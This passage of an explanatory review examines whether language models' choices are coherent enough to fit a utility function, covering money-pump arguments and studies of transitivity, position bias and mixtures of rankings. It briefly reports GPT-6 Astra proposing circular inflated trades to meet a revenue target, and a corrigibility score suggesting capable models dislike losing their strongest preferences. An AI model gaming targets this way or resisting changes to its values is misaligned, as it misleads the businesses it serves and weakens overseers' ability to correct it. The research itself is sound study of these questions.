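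Bales also doubts that capable systems will avoid every exploitable pattern of preferences. Companies compete fiercely, but many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when every director's preferences are transitive. Presumably nobody exploits these cycles often enough to make switching to another procedure worthwhile. A money pump does no harm unless someone knows about the preferences, has the goods to trade and wants to take advantage. Someone who wants to exploit a system can also lie to it, threaten it or use better knowledge of the stock market, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against any of these.

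Making a system coherent also takes effort that developers could instead spend on making it better at finance, for example. Maximizing expected utility can require an impractical amount of computation, although it is manageable for some simple utility functions or coarse descriptions of the world. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* concludes that a system with limited resources does not always do best by maximizing. A system that designs its own successor might have another reason not to make its preferences coherent. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor with transitive preferences must lack at least one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, for example, it will pay to replace C with A, even though the original system prefers C.

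Bales concludes that the disadvantages of complete immunity plausibly outweigh the benefits, but nobody has measured either. This conclusion is compatible with the weaker prediction, which Bales considers more promising, that development will push AI systems towards behaving like maximizers in the situations they meet most often, especially where people have the ability and motive to exploit them.

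### Coherence as a pressure

Grace defends a similar prediction against Shah's point that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. An observer may be able to describe a system's behaviour as coherent even when the preferences producing it conflict. Grace compares two parked cars. In one, a couple are happily sitting together. In the other, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are stationary, but we would expect the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off.

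In another of Grace's examples, a software assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week for less access than the original $5 membership gave, and can't attend the morning classes. We could invent a utility function that favours this exact sequence. But if the assistant wants its user to have both money and a good membership, it has a reason to change how it weighs them. Its developers also have a reason to change it, and a competing assistant without this flaw would have an advantage. Grace expects such corrections to make systems pursue their existing goals more consistently, rather than give them strange new goals such as twitching in a particular pattern.

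In the discussion of Grace's essay, Shah accepted this reasoning for a system that already cares about something, especially if what it cares about is fairly simple. He objected to the earlier inference that a system cares about something because it is intelligent. That inference doesn't follow from the mathematics, and he questioned whether GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, cared about anything. Grace proposed distinguishing systems with weak goals, which have some drive towards some outcomes some of the time, from systems with strong goals, which they pursue consistently. Shah and Grace largely agreed that coherence might move a system from weak goals to strong ones, and that neither knew how powerful the effect was.

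The AI researcher Richard Ngo had a more basic objection. Grace's argument depends on the system having internal preferences that differ from its behaviour, but nobody has a good account of what such preferences are in a real agent. Ngo compared expected utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies when its points reach zero. Theorems about health points might be true and even help doctors decide whom to treat first, but they would be a poor guide to designing an artificial liver. Ngo's objection is weaker when a system's goals are easy to identify. The gym assistant wastes its user's money whatever its internal preferences are, so its developers can correct the fault without a theory of them.

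### Do these arguments apply to language models?

A money pump works only on an agent whose losses add up, and a chatbot that answers one question and keeps no record doesn't accumulate losses. If its preferences among three charities are circular, a user who follows its advice in three separate conversations might pay three transfer fees and end up where they started, but the model itself loses nothing. An agent with incomplete preferences can protect itself by refusing any option worse than one it turned down, but only if it has a record of what it turned down. The text provides that record within one conversation, but not across conversations. If the donation agent swaps A+ for B on Monday and is offered A in a new session on Tuesday, it needs a memory file to know that it once had A+.

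According to AI Impacts, the prospect of losses would lead a system to reform itself only if the system could detect its inconsistency, faced a large enough chance of loss to make the problem a priority, wanted to become coherent as a result, and could change its own preferences. A deployed language model usually can't change its weights, although an agent might write itself a rule in its memory file. Any pressure on the weights toward coherence has to come from training and from developers' choices about which models to keep. Pretraining may work against coherence, because a model that accurately predicts what people write has to reproduce their inconsistencies. Reinforcement learning would penalize circular trades if the reward depended on the money left at the end of a task, but not if a grader scored only the politeness of each message.

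A model that samples its choices at random can lose money even if its utilities are consistent. Suppose a model at a temperature of 1 picks the malaria charity over the opera house 80% of the time. A broker repeatedly offers to switch the donation to whichever of the two the model doesn't currently have, for a $1 fee that is too small to affect its choices. The model accepts 80% of the offers to switch to the malaria charity and 20% of the offers to switch back. In the long run, it accepts 32 of every 100 offers and loses $32. With the same utilities, it would lose about $11 per 100 offers at a temperature of 0.5, and at zero it would switch at most once.

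We can calculate how large a loss randomness alone could explain. Suppose the broker leads a model round a cycle of n options, repeating each offer until the model accepts. If the model accepts offer i with probability pᵢ, it takes 1/pᵢ offers on average to accept it, so the share of offers that it accepts is

n / Σᵢ (1/pᵢ).

With fixed utilities and softmax noise at a temperature of 1, the average wait for a switch is 1/pᵢ = 1 + exp(−dᵢ) offers, where dᵢ is the gain in utility from that switch. The gains add up to zero over a full cycle, so the numbers exp(−dᵢ) multiply to 1 and their average is at least 1. The wait therefore averages at least two offers per switch, and the model accepts at most half of the offers. A model with circular preferences that accepts each switch 80% of the time would lose $80 in 100 offers, which no fixed utilities with this kind of noise could explain.

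A loss of more than half would still not prove that the preferences for charities were circular, because the position effects that Buchanan and Foster found could also cause it. If a model is indifferent between two charities but chooses whichever comes first in the prompt 80% of the time, a broker who always lists the new charity first will also collect $80 in 100 offers. Anyone testing for a money pump would therefore need to vary the order of the options. Buchanan and Foster warn that people who let a model make spending decisions also let it act on preferences that they may not be able to observe.

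Agents with budgets are more natural to test, because a researcher can record what they buy as prices change. Economists measure inconsistency in such purchases with the money pump index. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) gives a small example with three goods. A consumer spends $11 on one bundle when another would have cost $8. Later, at different prices, the consumer spends $9 on the second bundle when the first would have cost $7. The consumer has therefore paid extra to get each bundle instead of the other. A trader who bought the cheaper bundle each time and exchanged it for the consumer's, at the prices of the day, would make $3 and then $2, a total of 25% of the $20 the consumer spent. The example contains two more cycles, worth 12.5% and 20% of spending, and the average of the three is about 19%. Applied to a language model agent, the index would show both whether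 its purchases are inconsistent and how costly the inconsistencies are.

Researchers would also have to know what the agent is trying to achieve. *CoffeeBench* (2026) tests language model agents that run businesses in a simulated coffee economy. In one experiment, two coffee roasters each had a revenue target of $20,000. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran both, the agents made circular trades at inflated prices. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the second roaster, GPT-6 Astra proposed on the first day that each business buy the other's 30 kg of roasted coffee at $1,000 per kilogram, about 33 times the most that consumers would pay. Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined because the revenue would have had no economic substance. The swap would have left both businesses with the same amount of coffee and cash as before, but it would have added $30,000 to each one's recorded revenue, so the proposal made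 sense for an agent pursuing its target. An observer who recorded only coffee and cash could mistake the proposal for a sign of incoherent preferences.

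## How well does one utility function fit a model's choices?

One utility function fits a capable language model's choices well if researchers average over the order in which the options appear and count only which option wins more often. The fit is less reliable for close decisions, for changes in the question that shouldn't matter, and for the size of the utilities rather than their ranking. The main evidence for a good fit comes from Mazeika and colleagues (February 2025), while most of the evidence against it dates from the summer of 2026.

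### Choices between 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 one-sentence outcomes. In some, the model receives something, such as a kayak or $500,000. Others concern the wider world, such as global poverty falling by 10%, an asteroid devastating the Earth, or Japan granting citizenship to some AI systems. Each prompt described two outcomes, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers tested 18 open-weight and five proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They presented every pair in both orders, and in most experiments they ran each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1.

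To avoid testing all 124,750 pairs, the researchers began with a random selection, fitted a utility function to the answers, and used it to choose further pairs. They favoured pairs whose outcomes had similar fitted utilities and had appeared in few comparisons so far. The result is an elicited utility, a utility function fitted to a model's forced choices between described outcomes.

They used a Thurstonian model, which is a random utility model with normally distributed noise. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), and the probability of picking x over y is

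P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number is less than z.

Suppose the malaria charity has an average utility of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, while the opera house has an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The gap between the averages is 0.8, and the standard deviation of the difference is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. The language model should therefore pick the malaria charity with probability Φ(0.8), or 79%. If both standard deviations were half as large, the same gap would give Φ(1.6), or 95%.

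The fitting procedure adjusts the averages and standard deviations to bring the predicted probabilities as close as possible to the observed frequencies. It can fail because no fixed set of numbers can reproduce a cycle.

### A better fit in more capable models

Mazeika and colleagues drew trios of outcomes at random and estimated how often a model's choices among them were circular. Coin tosses would produce a cycle in 25% of trios, but the largest models did so in fewer than 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted comparisons left out of the fitting, and were more accurate for models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Zhou and Ackerman found a high fit again in 2026.

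Random trios are a fairly easy test, because few of them contain three outcomes of nearly equal value. Five hundred outcomes also form more than 20 million trios, so a cycle rate just under 1% would still leave about 200,000 cycles. The accuracy score is lenient too. It counts only which outcome the model chooses more often, so a 55–45 split counts the same as a 99–1 split.

The researchers then offered lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They estimated each lottery's utility from the model's choices and compared it with the expected utility calculated from the prizes. The two figures were closer for more capable models. The same was true of uncertain events without stated odds. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was roughly the probability-weighted average of the utilities of particular candidates winning.

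Another experiment looked for instrumental values, in which something is valued for what it leads to. The researchers wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting points and two possible endings. Suppose hard work leads to a promotion 70% of the time and slacking leads to one 20% of the time. If a promotion is worth 1 and no promotion 0, hard work should be worth 0.7 and slacking 0.2. The utilities of more capable models came closer to this pattern. When the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely, the utilities fitted the pattern badly. We would expect these results from a model that values hard work as a means to promotion, but also from one that has absorbed people's approval of both from its training text.

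Free-form questions tested whether the utilities apply outside the two-letter format. One asked which painting the model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. The largest models named the option with their highest elicited utility more than 60% of the time. A model that favoured the most famous painting in both formats would also give matching answers on this question, so the agreement doesn't show that the utilities produced the answer.

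Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes on a model's internal activity while it read a single outcome, and used them to predict the outcome's average utility and standard deviation. In larger models, these predictions accounted for the choices almost as well as the directly fitted utilities did. The activity therefore contains information about which outcomes a model will pick. However, the researchers did not test what happens to the choices when that activity changes, so this result doesn't establish the causal claim.

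The most widely applicable use of the utilities was to calculate exchange rates between goods. For each good, such as lives in a particular country, the researchers elicited utilities for different quantities N and fitted the curve

U(N) = a · ln N + b.

Two quantities are equivalent if their utilities are equal. If two countries have the same a and their values of b differ by d, one life in the favoured country is worth exp(d/a) lives in the other. For GPT-4o, this calculation equated one Japanese life with roughly ten American lives, and one atheist's life with roughly ten Christian lives. It also put GPT-4o's own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

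Small errors in the utilities have a large effect on these exchange rates. If a is 0.5, a shift of 0.35 in b doubles the rate. The published rates exclude goods for which the curve fitted badly.

Finally, Mazeika and colleagues calculated a corrigibility score, which measures how a model values changes to its own preferences. For many pairs of outcomes, they described a future in which the model's preference was reversed and elicited the model's utility for that future. The score is the correlation between that utility and the size of the original utility gap between the two outcomes. A low score means that the model particularly dislikes losing its strongest preferences. Scores fell as models became more capable, although the researchers note that this doesn't show that current models resist attempts to change their values.

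### Why researchers average over the order of the options

Suppose a language model answers "A" to every question. It picks the malaria charity in all ten prompts that list the charity first, and the opera house in all ten that list the opera house first. Each option wins 10 times out of 20, so the fitted utilities are equal and the model appears indifferent, just like a model that chooses at random. If the researcher had used only the first ten prompts, the model would have appeared to strongly prefer the charity.

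Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model that chooses the same letter in both orders is indifferent between the options, because the format gives it no other way to express indifference. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car. It chose the money in both orders when the researchers raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B" in close decisions. Averaging over both orders also made the fitted utilities much better at predicting new comparisons.

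A weak preference could produce the same pattern if a habit of answering "A" outweighs it. Suppose the temperature is 1, the model's preference for the charity over the opera house adds 1 to the charity's logit, and being listed as "A" adds 2 to either option's logit. With the charity listed first, its advantage is 3 and the model picks it 95% of the time. With the charity listed second, its advantage is −1 and the model picks it 27% of the time. The average is 61%, whereas a model with the same preference and no habit would pick the charity 73% of the time. Averaging the frequencies therefore makes the preference look weaker than it is. At a temperature of zero, the model would always answer "A" and look indifferent.

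When Buchanan and Foster can read a model's logits, they avoid this problem by averaging the logit gaps instead of the frequencies. In the example, this gives (3 − 1)/2 = 1, the true preference. Neither average describes what a particular user will see. GPT-4o's averaged choices between the car and the $3,000 are an even split, but it will choose the car if the user lists the car first.

Mazeika and colleagues also translated their prompts into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the question, changed the option labels and put long passages of software code before the question. The utilities from these different versions correlated strongly for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. A high correlation over many outcomes shows that the broad ranking is stable, but choices between outcomes with similar utilities could still change. Giving the model a persona had a much larger effect.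 When the researchers asked it to choose as particular politicians, the utilities for Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13.

### Making an outcome better in small steps

A model should ignore changes in wording but respond correctly to changes that matter. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested the second requirement in *Incoherent Values*. They took outcomes from the list by Mazeika and colleagues and arranged seven versions of each in a ladder, ordered by the strength of one feature that made the outcome more or less desirable. The original was in the middle, with three weaker versions on one side and three stronger versions on the other. A ladder might run from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one.

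Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the versions, and human reviewers flagged 35 ladders for revision. GPT-5.5 then checked that each ladder ran from worse to better, and 100 of the 146 ladders passed. The researchers compared every version with the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair, in both orders and at a temperature of zero.

If a model picks an average generator over some other outcome half the time, it should pick an excellent generator over that outcome at least half the time. Each pairing of a ladder with a comparison outcome gives a curve of seven win rates, and each model has 3,000 such curves. The monotonicity score is the percentage of curves that never fall from one step to the next. The table shows the scores of the six models that the researchers tested both with and without reasoning (writing out a chain of thought before answering).

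| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

The average over all 16 configurations was 59.5%. When the models had to choose between two versions of the same outcome, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. GPT-5.4 without reasoning did so 99% of the time, yet only 41% of its curves were monotonic. A model can therefore prefer an excellent generator to an average one and the average one to a holiday, yet prefer the holiday to the excellent generator.

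Larger models were not more coherent. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly more than GPT-5.4 scored with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs) might make the small model more coherent, but they did not test this. Six of their 16 configurations come from the GPT-5.4 family, so the evidence about scale is narrow. It is also consistent with the earlier finding that cycles become rarer in larger models, because a model can rank a fixed list of outcomes consistently and still respond erratically when one of them improves slightly.

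Reasoning raised the score of every model in the table except GLM-4.5. Tak and colleagues also found that models complied more with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms when they reasoned first, and that steering a model towards emotions such as fear modestly lowered its compliance. But reasoning does not always make choices more consistent. When Buchanan and Foster had four small models explain their reasoning before choosing, the average effect of an option's position grew in all four, rising from 0.17 to 2.63 logits in Llama 3.1 8B.

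The monotonicity score can be too low or too high. A curve fails if it dips even once, which may happen only because two neighbouring versions are too similar for the model to tell apart. But a flat curve passes, so a model whose choices were unaffected by the improvements would score 100%. This may have raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6, whose average win rates hardly rose from the worst versions to the best. With reasoning, only 58% of its curves had a statistically significant upward trend, the lowest share of any configuration.

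A version's position on its ladder still helped to predict the model's choices. The researchers fitted a regression to 80% of the comparisons and tested it on the rest. Given one trial in which the model picked the ladder outcome and one in which it didn't, the regression gave the first trial the higher probability of that pick 92% of the time, compared with 66% when the steps were shuffled. Models therefore respond to improvements in general, but not reliably at each step.

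### Portfolios and irrelevant changes

Buchanan and Foster studied a much narrower set of options, investment portfolios, which differ in only two numbers. Each prompt gave the expected return and the standard deviation of two portfolios, and the model answered with a single letter. The researchers fitted the utility function

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in per cent. A higher β means a stronger aversion to risk.

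Suppose portfolio A has an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 15%, and portfolio B has 10% and 30%. The term in brackets is 36 + 225 = 261 for A and 100 + 900 = 1,000 for B. B's expected return is 4 percentage points higher and its bracketed term is 739 higher, so B has the higher utility if β is less than 4/739, or about 0.0054. GPT-4o had an estimated β of 0.007, so it should usually pick A, while GPT-4o mini had 0.004 and should usually pick B. All twelve models were averse to risk, with values of β between 0.003 and 0.011.

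The function fitted well, explaining 89% to 98% of the variation in the seven open-weight models' logit gaps after a correction for position. The researchers also tested six conditions that a stable utility function should satisfy, scoring each from 0 to 1.

| Condition | What a consistent chooser does | Range of scores in the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answers with one of the letters on offer | 0.76–1.00 |
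| Monotonicity | Prefers a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk | 1.00 |
| Continuity | Passes through indifference as a portfolio gradually improves from worse to better than another | 1.00 |
| Transitivity | Ranks three portfolios without a cycle | 0.86–1.00 |
| Reflexivity | Gives two identical portfolios the same probability | 0.00–0.84 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeps the same odds between two portfolios when a clearly worse third one is added | 0.12–0.92 |

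Completeness here requires only that the model give a valid answer, which is a much weaker condition than being able to compare any two options. Independence of irrelevant alternatives also differs from the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom, which concerns mixing two lotteries with a third.

Models failed reflexivity because of the options' positions. When both options were the same portfolio, Gemma 4 31B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always chose the same letter. This costs the user nothing, since the portfolios are identical. Position matters more when the options are different but about equally good. In the open-weight models, the researchers counted how often a model chose the same letter after they swapped the portfolios:

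- When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, this happened in none of 1,260 comparisons.
- When the higher return came with a higher risk, it happened in 14%.
- When the two portfolios had about the same fitted utility, it happened in 42%.

Irrelevant alternatives often changed how strongly a model preferred one portfolio to another without changing which one it preferred. The score for this condition is 2/(1 + exp|D|), where D is the change in the log odds between the two original portfolios. Gemma 4 31B's average score of 0.12 corresponds to odds that grow or shrink by a factor of about 15. If the odds in favour of a portfolio fall from 10,000 to 1 to about 650 to 1, the model will still almost always pick it. If they start at 3 to 1, the same change makes the model more likely to pick the other portfolio.

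The wording of the prompt could also change the utility function itself. Llama 3.1 8B had a β of 0.009 with the original prompt, 0.006 with a reworded one and 0.0002 with a compact version that listed the same numbers. In the example above, it would therefore usually pick portfolio A with the original prompt and portfolio B with the compact one. Each prompt produced an almost perfectly consistent ranking, with a transitivity score of at least 0.98, but the rankings reflected very different attitudes to risk. Gemma 4 31B's β varied much less, from 0.0044 to 0.0050.

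Training can reduce some of these failures. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to follow the utility function, one with a β of 0.0001 and the other with a β of 0.0045, and penalized them for responding to position and irrelevant alternatives. On new portfolios, the estimated β values were 0.00009 and 0.0046, and reflexivity rose from 0.84 to about 0.99. The score for irrelevant alternatives rose from 0.92 to 0.95 in the first copy but fell to 0.80 in the more risk-averse one.

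### Dollar values on a user's behalf

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models for sums of money instead of choices. Each prompt described a user's preferences, and the model had to estimate what that user would pay, so the answers reflect the model's estimate of the user's utility function rather than a utility function of its own. Inconsistent answers are evidence against relying on the model for such estimates, but they don't show whether the model's own preferences are consistent.

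The researchers asked two kinds of question. In the first, they asked for the most the user would pay for an item, such as a flight. In the second, they described two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them. If all the answers reflect a single set of dollar values, the answers to the two kinds of question must be consistent with each other.

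Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay at most $400 for flight X, which costs $300, and at most $500 for flight Y, which costs $360. The user would gain $100 from buying X and $140 from buying Y. If the model is asked directly how much Y's price must change to make the user indifferent between the flights, it should answer "+$40". An answer of "−$20" would imply that the user prefers X at the current prices, which contradicts the model's own estimates.

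Ford and colleagues tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on flights, apartments and hotels. They wrote three descriptions of users for each category, giving nine tests per model, and asked every question 15 times to average out random variation. They allowed each item to have any dollar value, so a failure could not come from a wrong assumption about how users weigh comfort or location. Even so, five models failed all nine tests, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed four.

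With the best-fitting dollar values, the typical error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, but 19% to 45% for hotels. Depending on the model, its answers to the two kinds of question reliably differed in 42% to 88% of comparisons. In 2% to 13%, the model clearly favoured opposite offers, so a booking agent's choice would have depended on how it asked the question.

The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the user however much they have already spent. Someone with a fixed budget might reasonably violate this assumption. People's statements about what they would pay also depend on how a question is framed. Ford and colleagues did not compare the models with human respondents, so their results show that the models' estimates don't fit one set of dollar values, but not that the models are less consistent than the people they represent.

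### How a good fit and failed invariance can both be true

Most pairs of outcomes differ enough in utility that small disturbances don't change the choice. Suppose a model's utilities for 500 outcomes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and listing an outcome first has the same effect as adding 0.2 to its utility. Position can then decide the choice only when the two utilities differ by less than 0.2, which is true of about 11% of pairs. A utility function that ignores position would correctly predict the choice in the other 89%, whichever outcome is listed first.

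Averaging over both orders turns the failures in the remaining 11% into even splits, which the Thurstonian model predicts for outcomes with almost equal utilities. The fitted function therefore represents position bias as indifference. An even split could also come from a mixture of rankings that favour different outcomes, and the average alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

The ladders are a harder test because they concentrate on small differences and a model can fail at any of six steps. If a model's win rate moves in the right direction or stays level at 92% of steps, and the steps are independent, a whole curve will pass with probability 0.92⁶, or 61%, which is close to the average score Ajayi and colleagues found.

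A utility function may also fit a model's choices well under only one wording of a prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, each wording of the portfolio prompt had its own well-fitting utility function. Their average would describe the model's choices over a mixture of prompts, but could be wrong for each individual wording.

The order of a model's utilities is more robust than their sizes. Adding an irrelevant alternative can change the odds fifteenfold without changing which option the model favours, and a model can rank every flight consistently while giving contradictory dollar values. The lottery experiments give some evidence that the gaps between utilities are meaningful. But exchange rates depend on the sizes of the utilities, and an error too small to change most choices could still turn a rate of five lives to one into ten to one. Researchers who publish such a rate should therefore estimate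 it separately for several wordings and report the range.

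## Is there one ranking behind the choices, several, or none?

If a language model picks the malaria charity over the opera house 70% of the time, it may be applying one ranking with errors or switching between several rankings. Its choices may also fit no ranking. Two studies from late 2026 tested these possibilities and reached different conclusions, mainly because they defined rankings and pooled data differently. If a model does have several rankings, we also need to know whose they are, since one model can produce many personas.

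### Transitivity with probabilities

The usual transitivity test applies to definite preferences, so a chooser that picks probabilistically needs a different test. Let P(A,B) be the probability that it picks A over B.

Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if a model chooses A over B with probability at least 1/2, and B over C with probability at least 1/2, then it chooses A over C with probability at least 1/2. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, note that this holds for every trio of options exactly when a single utility function identifies the more likely choice in every pair. The function doesn't have to predict how likely that choice is.

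Strong stochastic transitivity requires P(A,C) to be at least as large as both P(A,B) and P(B,C). If A is better than B and B is better than C, the gap between A and C is at least as wide as either of the other two. If noise also affects every option in the same way, the choice between A and C should be at least as lopsided as the other two choices.

A mixture of rankings works differently. For each question, the chooser draws a complete ranking at random and follows it, so P(A,B) is the total probability of the rankings that place A above B. Every mixture satisfies

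P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1.

To see why, take a single ranking and count 1 for each statement that is true of it and 0 for each that is false. If A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C, and the left-hand side is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. In any other ranking, at most one of the first two terms is 1, so the total is at most 1. A mixture averages these totals across rankings, so its total can't exceed 1 either. For up to five options, choice probabilities that pass this test for every trio always fit some mixture, but larger sets need further conditions.

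The cycle in the pooled answers of the three personas described earlier is an example of the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet formalized in 1785. It breaks weak stochastic transitivity, because the charity beats the bank only one time in three. It still fits a mixture of consistent rankings, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 is exactly 1, the most that a mixture allows. If each option beat the next 80% of the time, the sum would be 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4, and no set of personas with consistent rankings could produce those answers.

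| Charity over opera house | Opera house over bank | Charity over bank | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 85% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 67% | 67% | 33% | No | No | Yes |
| 80% | 80% | 20% | No | No | No |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | Yes | No | No |
| 100% | 52% | 71% | Yes | No | Yes |

### One ranking with uneven noise

The last row of the table comes from a chooser with a single ranking. In the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, an outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next, and it can vary more for some outcomes than for others. Suppose the average utilities are 1.1 for the charity, 0.1 for the opera house and 0 for the bank, with standard deviations of 0.1 for both donations and 2 for the bank.

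- Between the charity and the opera house, the gap is 1.0 and the standard deviation of the difference is 0.14, so the charity wins almost 100% of the time.
- Between the opera house and the bank, the gap is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 2.00, so the opera house wins 52% of the time.
- Between the charity and the bank, the gap is 1.1 and the standard deviation is again 2.00, so the charity wins 71% of the time.

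Strong transitivity would require the charity to beat the bank almost every time. The classical version of Thurstone's model gives every option the same variance, according to *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026), and always satisfies strong transitivity. A violation is therefore evidence against one ranking with equal noise, but one ranking with unequal noise may still fit.

The same example shows that "one noisy ranking" and "a mixture of rankings" can describe the same choices. Each time the chooser answers, the noise puts the three options in some order, so every random utility model is also a mixture of rankings, even if only one order reflects the average utilities.

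### Several rankings in seven models

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven open-weight models on four tasks with 50 items each. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities had more people and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The car dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, an experiment on what people think self-driving cars should do. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in each task repeatedly, in both orders and with four versions of the instructions, some of which gave it a role, such as professional comedian.

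The researchers first tested for a single ranking with identically distributed noise, meaning that the random part of every item's utility follows the same distribution. They measured the choices' average shortfall from strong transitivity and compared it with the shortfall in simulated choices, where an item's chance of winning depended only on the gap between the two items' overall win rates. In nearly all cases, the real shortfall was larger than sampling error could explain.

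The excess remained when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time, so differences between prompts did not fully explain it. Its typical size ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to about 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas. Some violations were cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

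Chawla and colleagues state that all random utility models satisfy strong transitivity, and conclude that no single utility function with noise explains the choices. The bank example shows that this is too strong. A real cycle would also rule out a Thurstonian model, but the average shortfall combines cycles with milder violations that unequal noise could produce.

They then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings. Each answer comes from one of the rankings, drawn with fixed probabilities. Within a ranking, the probability of picking item i over item j is

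P(i,j) = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + exp(θⱼ − θᵢ)),

where θᵢ and θⱼ are the items' scores in that ranking and α is the probability of tossing a coin instead of using the scores. The coin toss allows for models that decline to choose and say they will answer at random.

The researchers counted the rankings using an effective number, which gives less weight to rare ones. If ranking k has probability πₖ, the effective number is exp(−Σₖ πₖ log πₖ). Two equally likely rankings count as 2, while two with probabilities of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4.

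| Model | Car dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64† | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49† | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81† | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97† | 1.00 | 1.11 |

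The estimates marked † are less reliable because the fitting procedure did not converge properly. Values near 5 also need caution because the method allowed at most five rankings and, in simulations, recovered five less accurately than smaller numbers.

One ranking was enough to explain the choices in eight of the 28 cases, even though all eight had failed the test for a single ranking with identical noise. Failing that test is therefore not in itself evidence of several rankings. The cause could instead be noise that differs between items, noise that is correlated across items, or a habit of comparing different features in different pairs.

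Multiple rankings may reflect different values or only confusion. On the car dilemmas, people's answers fitted a mixture of rankings. The most common, with a weight of 59%, protected children and pregnant women, while another, with a weight of 26%, protected doctors and executives at their expense. These look like rival moral views, and Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembled the more common one. But DeepSeek-R1 14B also had several rankings of cities by population. Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, came third in two of them and 41st in the most common one. The researchers attribute this to persistent confusion about particular cities.

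To check for overfitting, they held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture did at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives. This is good evidence that the mixture describes the choices better than a single ranking does, although both could still fit poorly.

### Sixty sets of moral choices

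In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion after testing five other models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 Fast. They wanted to know whether a model's answers ranked seven moral principles, including fairness, loyalty and care for others' physical wellbeing. In each prompt, they described two wrongs, such as a boy setting traps for stray cats and a professor giving a student a bad grade out of dislike, and asked which was worse. Each wrong violated one of the principles.

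They divided the wrongs into six blocks by severity and presented every pair in both orders. With five models, this made 60 sets of 21 choices. They tested each set separately:

- 36 sets fitted one weak ranking, in which the higher-ranked principle's violation had a probability of at least 50% of being chosen as worse.
- 8 sets fitted a decisive ranking, in which this probability was at least 90% in every pair. Six of the eight came from GPT-5.2.
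- 13 sets fitted some mixture of rankings.

If a model picked a favourite in each of the 21 pairs by coin toss, its choices would fit any single ranking only 0.24% of the time, so chance can't explain 36 matches out of 60. The order of the options within each pair could explain some of them. If a researcher lists the principles in the same sequence in every pair, a model that always answers "1" produces a perfect ranking, and swapping the two options in every pair reverses that ranking.

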